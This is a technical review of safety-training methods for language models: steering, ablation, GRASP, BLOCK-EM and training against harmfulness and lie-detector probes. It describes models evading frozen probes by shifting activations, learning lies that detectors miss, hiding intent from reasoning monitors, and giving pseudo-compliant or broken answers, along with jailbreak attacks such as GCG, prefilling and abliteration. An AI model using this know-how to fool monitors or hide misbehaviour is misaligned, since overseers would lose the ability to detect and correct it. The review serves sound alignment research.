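All six models became more robust to noise, by very different amounts. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved least. LAPT kept only a tenth of the change that training had made to its weights, presumably because keeping more would have lowered its accuracy too much. CommonsenseQA scores were stable because λ was chosen to keep them stable, so the GSM8K mathematics scores are a fairer test, and five of the six fell slightly. Over-refusal could be a larger problem, because LAPT trains only on safe answers to harmful requests, but the published capability tests would not detect it.

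The most vulnerable layer moved in every model, in one case from layer 27 to layer 14. LAPT chooses its layers before training and never updates them. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* (2024) describes an older method that re-selects the most critical layers during training, an approach that might also suit LAPT.

Results were mixed on two further sets of harmful requests. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 62.8% to 15.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but only from 37.1% to 33.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The preprint has no comparison with noise at randomly chosen layers either, so the improvements could come mostly from training under noise in general rather than from knowing which layers are fragile.

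### Knowing where and knowing which way

Gu and colleagues also built a version of the attack that replaces random noise with a direction computed from gradients, using a harmful answer as the target. With the same rescaling, this raised the success rate even at the most vulnerable layer, from 45% to 74% on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and from 41% to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Training against random noise may not protect a model against a chosen direction. A small random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has only 1/64 of the effect of the worst vector of the same length, so a model that barely withstands random noise of a given length may fail under a well-aimed perturbation 64 times shorter. The noise in these experiments is too large for that calculation to hold exactly. Gu and colleagues' results for patched models do not include the gradient-based attack, which would have settled the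 question.

Defences built around a single direction have the reverse problem. Random noise is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction and is as likely to strengthen the component along it as to weaken it. If such noise still breaks safety for two in five requests at one layer, then training a model to withstand the loss of that component may leave it vulnerable to other disturbances. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites a related finding that steering vectors closer to the refusal direction do more damage to safety, but that removing their component along it does not fully undo the damage.

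The noise experiments don't prove that refusal depends on other directions, though. Noise with the same norm as the activation obscures every signal to some extent, including the one along the refusal direction, and a model trained to refuse without that signal might tolerate noise better than an ordinary one. Gu and colleagues tested only ordinary released models, so adding the same noise to models trained with ReFAT or DeepRefusal would be an easy way to test this.

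## Steering along or removing harmful traits during fine-tuning

ReFAT and DeepRefusal suppress refusal while the model trains on examples of refusals. Two methods from July 2025 instead use directions for harmful traits, such as malice or flattery, while a model trains on flawed data. They are meant to let the model learn the narrow content of the data without the accompanying trait. One of them, preventative steering, adds the harmful direction during training, which can make the finished model less harmful.

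### How the target changes the result

Suppose a score measures how strongly a model expresses a harmful trait, and the original model scores 0. During training the score is a + s, where a comes from what the weights have learned and s comes from steering. If the training answers correspond to a score of t, the loss is lowest when a + s = t, so training moves a towards t − s. When training ends, the steering is removed and the model's score is a.

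| Training answers | t | s | Learned a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no steering | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful, with steering | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The model's own usual answers, with steering | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Safe, with steering | −1 | 2 | −3 |

When a model is steered toward a harmful trait while being fine-tuned on safe answers, it has to learn to outweigh the steering. It over-corrects, so it stays safe by a wide margin once the steering stops. This method is a form of adversarial training, as is ReFAT, which subtracts the refusal direction during training. If the fine-tuning answers are harmful instead, the steering already supplies the trait, so the weights don't need to change to produce it.

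### Preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They extract a direction for each trait as follows:

1. Write instructions that tell the model to display the trait, opposite instructions, and questions that give it an opportunity to do so.
2. Collect answers under both kinds of instruction, and let a judge model discard those that don't fit.
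3. At each layer, take the difference in means over the answer tokens: v = mean(trait) − mean(opposite).

The same method gives vectors for evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user regardless of the truth) and hallucination (inventing facts). *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a version in which the final vector is an average over five pairs of opposing instructions. During fine-tuning, a developer adds εv to h at every token, usually at a single middle layer.

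Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested steering during fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with two sets of evil training data, one moderate and one extreme. In one example from the extreme set, the answer to a question about helping people become more open-minded is to gaslight and isolate them. A judge scored 200 answers from each trained model for evil, from 0 to 100. Ordinary fine-tuning produced scores of 34.3 on the moderate data and 91.7 on the extreme data. Steering with ε = 2 reduced these to 1.3 and 33.3, and ε = 9 reduced the score on the extreme data to 2.8.

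Stronger steering also blocks harmless learning. Grant and colleagues rewrote the extreme answers in capital letters, which the model should be able to learn without becoming evil. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 99.4% capitals, and steering with ε = 2 cut this to 50.8%. At ε = 3 and above, the model learned almost no evil, but it also didn't learn to write in capitals.

Other groups studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden vulnerabilities, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on four datasets of such behaviour while steering towards evil at a strength of 5. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers without and with steering.

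| Training data | Unrelated questions | Questions like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 → 0.1 | 51.6 → 51.3 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 → 1.0 | 22.7 → 3.9 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 → 0.2 | 51.7 → 29.7 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 → 1.8 | 16.8 → 6.2 |

Steering removed 96.6% of the broad misalignment on average and made answers more coherent. The second column measures whether the model still learned the narrow task. In these experiments that task is a bad habit, but a successful method should leave it intact. Steering left it intact only for insecure code. The other datasets teach harmful advice, which probably overlaps more with the evil vector. Each figure comes from a single run.

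It is also unclear how widespread the problem is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

### Partial suppression and effects on refusal

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, got much weaker results for the other two traits. They trained three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised trait scores to 89–100%. The table shows the trait score after training with the strongest steering they used (a coefficient of 3), and how often each model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench when trained without and with that steering.

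| Model | Trait | Trait score with steering | HarmBench compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 → 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 → 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 → 48 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |

Steering towards hallucination barely reduced hallucination but restored much of the refusal that fine-tuning had removed. This may be because the "opposite" answers used to build the vector include many admissions of ignorance, which resemble refusals. The vector would then point away from declining to answer, and training would compensate by making the model more willing to decline. The effect wasn't uniform, and both Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Sycophancy steering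 raised the 14B model's compliance with those prompts from 42% to 59%, although its HarmBench score did not change. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points in any of these experiments, so a developer who tested only general ability would have missed these effects.

Grant and colleagues also found hallucination hard to suppress. Its score on Qwen2.5 7B fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. Both groups steered at one layer. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, had more success steering at all layers, although on a different task. They taught the same model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each in 20 phrasings, which also made it more likely to hallucinate. They then compared preventative steering with steering away from hallucination after training.

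Steering after training and preventative steering, which is applied during training, could both bring hallucination back to its original level. Steering after training lowered accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 37% and substantially damaged MMLU scores. Preventative steering left accuracy at 79% and MMLU scores intact. This is the strongest argument for intervening during training, because steering a finished model disturbs everything it computes along that direction, including what it needs to recall the facts.

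### Why training pushes back

Grant and colleagues checked whether the gradient behaves as the worked example predicts. If the loss is ½(a + s − t)², gradient descent pushes a in proportion to t − s − a. At the start, a = 0, so for harmful data with t = 2 the push is +2 without steering, 0 with s = 2 and −1 with s = 3.

They measured the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. On the extreme data, the cosine was +0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with it, so steering reversed the push along the vector. The loss was lowest when they added 0.75 times the vector, so t in the example is about 0.75, well below the coefficient of 2 they used in training. The model should therefore have over-corrected, and it did: with steering off, its activations were 7.0 units lower along the evil vector than the original model's, while ordinary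 fine-tuning had raised them by 5.7 units.

This model still scored 33.3 for evil despite its lower average activation along the evil vector, so it must have learned some of the behaviour another way. This is possible because the cosines are tiny, which means nearly all of the gradient lies in other directions.

To test whether the push along the evil vector matters, the group changed the gradient directly for one epoch (one pass through the data) without steering. Ordinary training on evil data gave an evil score of 90.0. When they forced the gradient component along the evil vector to point away from evil at every layer, the score fell to 0.5. Forcing it towards evil gave a score of 97.7 even on harmless data, but also badly damaged coherence. Deleting the component left the score almost unchanged at 89.6, because the model could still learn the trait through other directions.

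Preventative steering can also reduce a trait that the model already has. Grant and colleagues made a model evil and then continued training it on the extreme data. With steering, its evil score was 61 points lower than without it.

It may be possible to prevent harmful traits without using a direction. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" during training and removes it afterwards. Grant and colleagues compared this with steering, matching the strength of the two methods as closely as they could by their effect on learning capitals. On Llama 3.1 8B, the evil score after training was 0.9 with prompting and 55.8 with steering. Kaczér and colleagues used stronger steering and found the reverse on Qwen. After training on bad legal advice, 16.5% of unrelated answers were misaligned with prompting and 1.0% with steering. Which method works better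 seems to depend on the model, the steering strength and the prompts.

### Steering towards harm on harmless data

Most of these experiments train on harmful data, unlike adversarial training, which uses safe data. Chen and Arditi came closest to training on safe data. They steered towards evil, sycophancy or hallucination while training on correct medical answers, and also on answers the model had generated itself, for which t is 0. Sycophancy and hallucination, which the original model showed to some degree, fell to about zero, while MMLU scores hardly changed. The drop agrees with the over-correction in the worked example.

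The evil score was zero from the start, so it couldn't show any over-correction. Chen and Arditi also measured only traits and MMLU. A model trained to give safe answers under evil steering might resist jailbreaks or later attempts to steer it towards evil, but they didn't test this. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports suggestive evidence from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Amplification forward steering during that training made later steering along refusal vectors less effective, especially in the negative direction. The other training methods preserved the vectors' function.

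Steering towards evil also did little harm on most of the innocuous tasks that Kaczér and colleagues tried. Their model learned algebra with redefined operators about as well as usual, and its score on questions in Faroese rose from 41.6% to 48.8%. The exception was reinforcement learning on school mathematics, which raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without steering. With evil steering at strength 1, accuracy after training was only 66.0%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38.3%.

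The worked example suggests why, since it assumes fixed training answers and hence a fixed t. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers, so steering changes the data as well as the activations. The model is then rewarded for answers that work with the vector present, but it is tested without the vector.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in July 2025, removes unwanted directions during fine-tuning instead of adding them. It finds candidate directions using either principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which a set of activations varies most, or a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of tens of thousands, each with its own direction. A person or a model then decides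 which directions represent an unwanted concept. Fine-tuning proceeds as usual, but with the chosen directions projected out of the residual stream.

In the worked example, ablation sets the score to 0 whatever the value of a, so the removed direction gets no gradient and a doesn't change, as with the refusal direction. But a model can't fit refusal examples without refusing, so it has to learn to refuse some other way. It can fit insecure code without malice, so with the malicious direction ablated it may learn only to write insecure code. If the training answers were openly malicious, the model would presumably learn malice some other way.

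*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares the published CAFT results with those of its own method, GRASP. All figures are for a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. "Misaligned" is the percentage of answers to general questions that were malicious, excluding incoherent answers. "Task" is the percentage of coding answers with a vulnerability, which was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

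| Method | Misaligned | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 92.3 |

CAFT with principal components removes most of the misalignment but keeps only 83% of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning made on the task. CAFT with a sparse autoencoder keeps 88% of it but removes less than half of the misalignment.

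Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blame the loss on ablation itself, since the original model may use the removed direction for legitimate work. GRASP leaves the activations alone and restricts the weight updates. For each weight matrix it has an unwanted rank-one pattern uvᵀ, where v is the input direction that the pattern responds to and u is the output direction it writes. At every step it removes that pattern from the gradient g:

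g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The model keeps whatever use it already made of the pattern but can't strengthen it. This was not enough when the pattern was a difference in means computed from labelled data. Misalignment returned in the second epoch as the model began using other directions. Grant and colleagues' failed attempt to block evil by deleting one gradient component also suggests that blocking a single direction is not enough.

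In a second test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used political leaning as the spurious cue. They fine-tuned a small model on Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning, and asked it about healthcare, immigration and gun control. The probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 0.336 to 0.473. Ablation during training, using a direction found by GRASP, lowered it only to 0.459, compared with 0.416 for ablation after training and 0.397 for GRASP. Ablation during training therefore undid about a tenth of the increase, and GRASP undid a little over half.

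### Sparse-autoencoder features as training targets

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses sparse-autoencoder features in a third way, by penalising increases in them during fine-tuning. To choose the features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu first made Llama 3.1 8B misaligned by training it on bad financial advice. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts and, out of about 131,000 features at layer 20, picked the 250 that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most. They then steered along each one to find features that both made the original model misaligned and made the misaligned model behave better. After adjusting the steering strength to keep answers coherent, they kept the 20 best.

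They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, with activation z in the current model and z₀ in the original, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

If z₀ is 1, a rise to 1.5 adds a penalty of 0.25, and a fall to 0.8 adds none. For features that decrease with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead. The model can therefore keep using every feature at its original level.

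The features BLOCK-EM found using financial advice also worked on six other kinds of data, including bad health advice and vulnerable code. Averaged over the six, penalizing changes in these features reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by a relative 4.1%. Twenty random features gave no protection, and the 20 with the largest shifts gave only some, so choosing features with steering tests mattered. BLOCK-EM also protected better than preventative steering at similar levels of task learning.

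These results came after one epoch. With longer training, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing every layer after the twentieth did not stop it, so changes in later layers could not fully explain the return. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the fine-tuned model's layer-20 activations with the original model's at each generated token, the misalignment disappeared. They concluded that the misalignment now relied on other features at or before that layer. A second search found new ones, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. Coalson and Hong saw refusal move in much the same way under repeated ablation, though in their work this was the desired outcome rather than a failure of the method.

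### When nobody has identified the trait

Preventative steering depends heavily on having the right vector. In Grant and colleagues' tests on evil data, a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait and a sycophancy vector left 95%. A vector for a related trait sometimes helps, as when the evil vector reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but only at a strength of 5. Knowing the trait's name may not be enough to find its vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that some models treat evil as a matter of safety policy, and that the standard method does not recover its direction in them. This is unsurprising, because the method needs the model to act evil on request.

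BLOCK-EM needs an example of the failure, but the example can come from a different domain. The method transferred from financial advice to vulnerable code, which suggests that one known case can protect against others that share a mechanism.

GRASP needs no label. It fine-tunes the model once normally, treats the strongest pattern in each weight update (the top singular vectors) as the unwanted trait, and then fine-tunes again from the start with that pattern blocked. This is meant to work because an incidental trait pushes the weights in the same direction on every training example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the method finds the trait if the trait is consistent across examples, the task is complex, and the trait contributes much more to the gradient than the task does. On a simple task, the strongest pattern could be the task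 itself, so they advise inspecting it before removing it. They chose datasets where these conditions plausibly held and where they knew which bias to measure, so GRASP has not yet been tested on a trait that nobody expected.

Some methods don't require finding a mechanism. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% of ordinary instruction data, excluding refusals and choosing examples to which misaligned models from other domains assigned unusually low probability. This removed 94.3% of broad misalignment, nearly as much as preventative steering, and preserved the narrow task on all four datasets. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) stops training early. In the seven runs that became misaligned, models had learned 93% of the task on average before misalignment appeared. The same paper rates CAFT's trade-off as better but notes that CAFT requires interpretability work for each model.

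Early stopping still requires a test that detects the misalignment, and standard tests can miss it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models treated with inoculation prompting, or with added harmless data, could look safe under general questioning but misbehave when a prompt resembled the training data. It did not test preventative steering, but in Grant and colleagues' experiments, the evil score of 33.3 that remained after steering fell close to zero when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

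## Training against probes: frozen and updated detectors

Most of the methods so far alter a model's activations during training and train it to give a particular answer despite the change. A developer with a probe can instead leave the activations alone, let the model answer freely, and penalise it whenever the probe classifies the activations behind the answer as harmful or dishonest. Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen tried this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The outcome depended mainly on whether they kept the probe fixed or refitted it as the model changed.

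Probe-guided fine-tuning trains the model to move its activations to the harmless side by itself, whereas in ReFAT an adversary pushes them there. The probe is applied to the tokens of the answer, not the request, in the hope that the answer will look harmless inside the model because it is harmless. Training involves no perturbations and gives the model no refusals to imitate. If the developer refits the probe after every step, training resembles the min-max problem of adversarial training, with an inner search over the probe's weights instead of over perturbations.

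### The loss

The group started from two models that comply with harmful requests: an abliterated Llama 3 8B Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism. They fitted a probe at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled for safety. For the activation h of one answer token, the probe computes

z(h) = w · h + b

and a positive score means "harmful". At each training step the model answers eight harmful and eight benign prompts in its own words, and LoRA updates lower the loss

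L = (1/|T|) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β · KL(p_original ‖ p_θ)

where T is the set of answer tokens and k runs over the probes, if there are several. The 1 is a margin. A token with a score of 2 costs 3, a token at −0.5 costs 0.5, and a token at −1 or below costs nothing, so the loss stops pushing once a token is safely past the boundary. The second term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have drifted from those of the original model. Its weight β was 4 for Llama and 16 for Mistral.

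This loss doesn't measure whether an answer is good. Its gradient also passes only through the activations of words the model has already written, so it never directly rewards choosing different words. Training changes the state at layer 19, and the later layers then produce different text from it.

The group also used sets of 16 probes at the same layer. A token counts as harmful if any of the 16 gives it a positive score, so the harmless region is a polytope where no probe's score is positive. When fitting the set, they required all 16 probes to score a benign token as harmless, but assigned each harmful token to one probe that had to flag it. Most experiments with sets applied the probes to non-linear features, ReLU(Eh + e), which allows curved boundaries. The number of probes mattered little on Mistral, where sets of 1 to 64 reached similar combinations of safety and ability.

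A frozen probe keeps its initial weights. A continuously updated probe gets further training after each change to the model, 2,000 steps for a single probe and 500 for a set. Fitting a new probe from scratch each time worked about as well on most tests.

### How activations cross a fixed boundary

Training against frozen probes reduced the probe loss to zero, but the models stayed harmful. Their scores on StrongREJECT, which uses a judge to rate harmful answers from 0 to 1, remained above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. Training against updated probes reduced the scores sharply.

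A model can satisfy a frozen probe without changing its behaviour. Suppose harmful answers average a score of +1.5 and benign ones −1.5, and a harmful token adds 2.5 to the loss. If the early layers add the same vector to every activation, lowering all scores by 3, harmful answers average −1.5 and add nothing to the loss, while benign ones average −4.5. The gap is still 3, so the later layers can separate the two as easily as before, and with a small adjustment they can respond to −1.5 as they did to +1.5. The drift penalty doesn't prevent this, because it compares only the network's final predictions, and only on benign exchanges.

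The group observed this kind of shift in plots of the abliterated Llama's activations over the first five steps, where the harmful and benign clusters moved across the boundary together but stayed separate from each other. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a conference abstract on the same method, also describes the evasion as a translation across a fixed boundary.

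Refitting the probe removes the benefit of the shift. In the example, a probe refitted after the shift would put its boundary at −3 on the old scale, halfway between the two clusters. Harmful answers would again sit 1.5 above the boundary and receive a penalty of 2.5. The real probes had to adjust to more than a shift, since the updated linear probe rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. At that angle, its final direction is almost unrelated to its first.

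Updating the probes worked better here than recomputing the refusal direction did in the DeepRefusal experiments, perhaps because each refitted probe has to separate labelled harmful answers from benign ones. BLOCK-EM's fixed penalties lost much of their effect, as the frozen probes did, but only with longer training.

### Robustness to attacks

For the attack tests, the group used the model from the training step with the lowest StrongREJECT score on 100 prompts, among steps where the model kept 95% of its original ability in general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They then tested it on 40 different harmful prompts. The comparison method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. The table gives StrongREJECT scores, where lower is safer.

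| Training | Mistral, asked directly | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, prefilling | Llama, asked directly | Llama, GCG | Llama, prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
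| 16 non-linear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Meta's original safety training | – | – | – | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

On Mistral, training against updated probes beat DPO on every reported measure. In a separate comparison that gave all methods the same paired data, DPO needed 5,000 pairs to match probe training's trade-off between safety and ability. Steering the finished model did worse than probe training at every amount of data.

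DPO has the lowest GCG score on Llama, 0.03 with 750 pairs, but the same model scores 0.52 on plain requests, so an attacker would just leave out the suffix. GCG also lowered the untrained Llama's score, from 0.76 to 0.34, so on these models its suffixes disrupted harmful answers more than they encouraged them. The group optimised every suffix towards one generic opening, "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide:", within a fixed compute budget. The GCG scores are therefore weak evidence of how robust the DPO model and the other abliterated models are.

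Prefilling is more informative. It raises Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.59 after Meta's original safety training, but only from 0.05 to 0.07 after training against 16 updated probes. The probe training probably prepared the model for this attack. An abliterated model usually starts by complying, so at least the early training steps penalised harmful activations in answers that began with compliance, over as many as 256 tokens. DeepRefusal's harmful openings give the model similar training.

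None of the attacks were designed to evade the probes, and attackers have previously broken defences based on a model's activations by optimising against them.

The group also ran Heretic, the abliteration tool, on the trained models. Harmfulness scores changed by between −0.03 and +0.07 for the models trained against continuously updated probes. These changes are smaller than the noise in the test, since the Llama model trained against a single updated probe scored 0.35 before abliteration but 0.22 in the attack tests, on the same 40 prompts. The standard Llama 3 8B went from 0.09 to 0.76. Scores rose by 0.18 to 0.22 for three of the four models trained against probes that were refitted from scratch.

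Heretic was unlikely to have much effect because it tries 200 edits and keeps the one that leaves the fewest refusals, and these models hardly ever refuse. An attacker who instead chose the edit that produced the most harmful answers might do better.

A cruder attack, fine-tuning the model, worked completely. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the score of the Llama model trained against 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama's score rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. One possible reason, which the group did not test, is that the probe training is a small update on top of an abliterated model and further training easily overrides it. The standard model also lost its safety once at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful. So the method doesn't make a downloadable model hard to misuse, and a developer who fine-tunes such a model for an innocent purpose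 could undo its safety without noticing.

### What the models write instead of refusing

Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers from the selected models. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" in cooking is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A request for a script that secretly mines cryptocurrency on someone else's computer produced code that imitated such a script but did no such mining. The group calls this pseudo-compliance. In other cases the model changed the subject, answering a question about counterfeit money with reflections on the beauty of nature.

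A large share of the answers, particularly from Mistral, was broken text. For example, one plan for writing fake reviews consisted of the numbers 1 to 61. The loss doesn't distinguish between a refusal, a recipe and a list of numbers, as long as the probe's score is low enough. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports the reinterpretations and changes of subject, but its abstract doesn't mention broken text.

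StrongREJECT scores don't fully capture this drawback. In one case, the model responded enthusiastically to a request for a guide to manipulating a person into suicide, then turned to listening and professional help. A measure of usable instructions might count that answer as harmless, but no developer would want a product to give it. A clear refusal also lets users know that they won't get what they asked for, whereas users who receive fake code have to find out that it doesn't work.

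The low over-refusal figures need the same caution, because XSTest scoring checks for refusals, and a model that has learned to evade dangerous-sounding topics could fail a harmless question without refusing it. The models refused at most 6% of the 250 safe XSTest questions, close to the rate before training. Instruction-following scores fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on Llama with either type of updated probe, though the test had only 100 prompts and Meta's own safety-trained version scored 0.52.

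### Honesty under pressure

The honesty experiments had fewer of these problems. The group trained Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, against probes for dishonesty at layers 20 to 35. They trained the probes on examples from Liars' Bench in which a model answers honestly or follows an instruction to deceive. They then tested the model on MASK, a benchmark in which a model is first asked plainly what it believes and then pressured to say the opposite.

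The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear probes, while general ability stayed near its original level and the answers remained coherent. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model made up stories of whistleblowers and suppressed documents, while the trained model objected that the fossil evidence is overwhelming. In another example, a system prompt told the model to protect the Church of Scientology's image, and a user asked for a yes or no on whether members had targeted critics. The original model answered "No", which contradicted its own stated belief, and the trained model answered "yes".

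The reported increases are probably slightly too high, because the group chose the most honest checkpoint from up to 30 training steps using the same 100 MASK questions on which they report the result. With only 100 questions, the differences between the three kinds of probe could also be due to chance. An increase of 16 to 28 points is harder to attribute to selection or chance, especially as MASK looks quite different from the instructed lies in the training data.

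It is unclear why the text stayed intact in the honesty experiment but not in the harmlessness one. Perhaps fluent answers are easier to find on the honest side of the boundary, because Qwen already gives them when it isn't pressured. An abliterated model asked for bomb instructions has lost its usual harmless answer, the refusal, and has to produce a different one. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different models and numbers of layers.

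### Scoring answers with the original model's activations

A model in training can evade a frozen probe by shifting its activations only if the probe reads those activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) avoid this by passing the trained model's text through the original model and running the probes there. Their probes flag factual claims that are likely to be false. The model then decides whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and other probes reward good corrections. The complete system made hallucinations 58% less likely for Gemma 3 12B. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims unprompted. The rest came from the monitoring system, which inserts the corrections into the answer.

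If the probe reads the original model's activations, the model being trained can't evade it by shifting its own activations, but it can still learn to write text that fools the probe. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) shows how this can happen. Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector, a linear probe on a model's activations, only to help label the training data. A true answer earned a reward of 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. If the detector caught a share p of lies at random, lying would earn 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p on average. Lying would therefore beat honesty only when p was below one third.

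A detector misses some kinds of lies more often than others, and a model that tries many answers can learn which lies it misses. With GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, some of the trained models evaded the detector and lied in over 85% of cases. Models trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers and so explores much less, lied in under 25% of cases at realistic detection rates. GRPO also produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or the penalty for drifting from the original model was strong enough.

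An earlier experiment may show the same evasion of frozen probes as the Zurich and Tübingen work. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on toxic comments and added a frozen probe's score to the loss as a penalty. Toxic answers rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The probes still appeared to work afterwards, with an AUC of at least 0.94. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random toxic example above a random harmless one. It depends only on how the examples are ranked, so it would stay the same if every score fell by an equal amount, even if no example crossed the alarm threshold any more.

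Wehner and Fritz got better results when they used the probe to choose the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. Toxicity fell from 23% to about 14%, compared with 11% when a text classifier chose the answers. New probes fitted after training reached an AUC of 0.926 when a single probe had chosen the answers and 0.770 when the classifier had. Training on outputs alone can apparently make a property harder for probes to detect, though these are single runs and Wehner and Fritz call the results noisy.

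### The dispute over training on internals

Many safety researchers think developers should not train against probes at all. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) argues that a developer should train only on a model's final output, never on what interpretability tools reveal about how the model produced it. People use those tools to detect misbehaviour, and training against them rewards the model for anything that prevents detection, including hiding the misbehaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some that are only harder to detect.

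The main evidence for Mowshowitz's warning concerned written reasoning, not activations. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising "bad thoughts" in a model's reasoning helped early in training. With more training, the model learned to hide its intent, and the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, defended research on training against probes in February 2026, and the Zurich and Tübingen group agree with him. All training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. Experiments can settle how much such training damages the tools. But Nanda worried more about probes that developers keep retraining than about frozen ones. A new probe may still be able to read a model that evades a frozen probe,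 whereas constant retraining of the probe pushes the model to become unreadable to any probe. Mowshowitz disagreed with the emphasis on fixed monitors for another reason, writing that with a monitor that changes, "you should essentially get the same effect."

The new experiments contradict that prediction about behaviour, at least for probes and over a short training run. Training against frozen probes led to evasion, while training against updated probes led to less harmful answers. Harmfulness and dishonesty also remained largely readable. After training against updated probes, a new linear probe separated harmful from benign answers with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.98 and 0.99 after training, compared with 0.99 before. The one sign of the damage Nanda feared was that harmfulness became harder to read at some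 of the later layers when the group refitted probes from scratch at every step.

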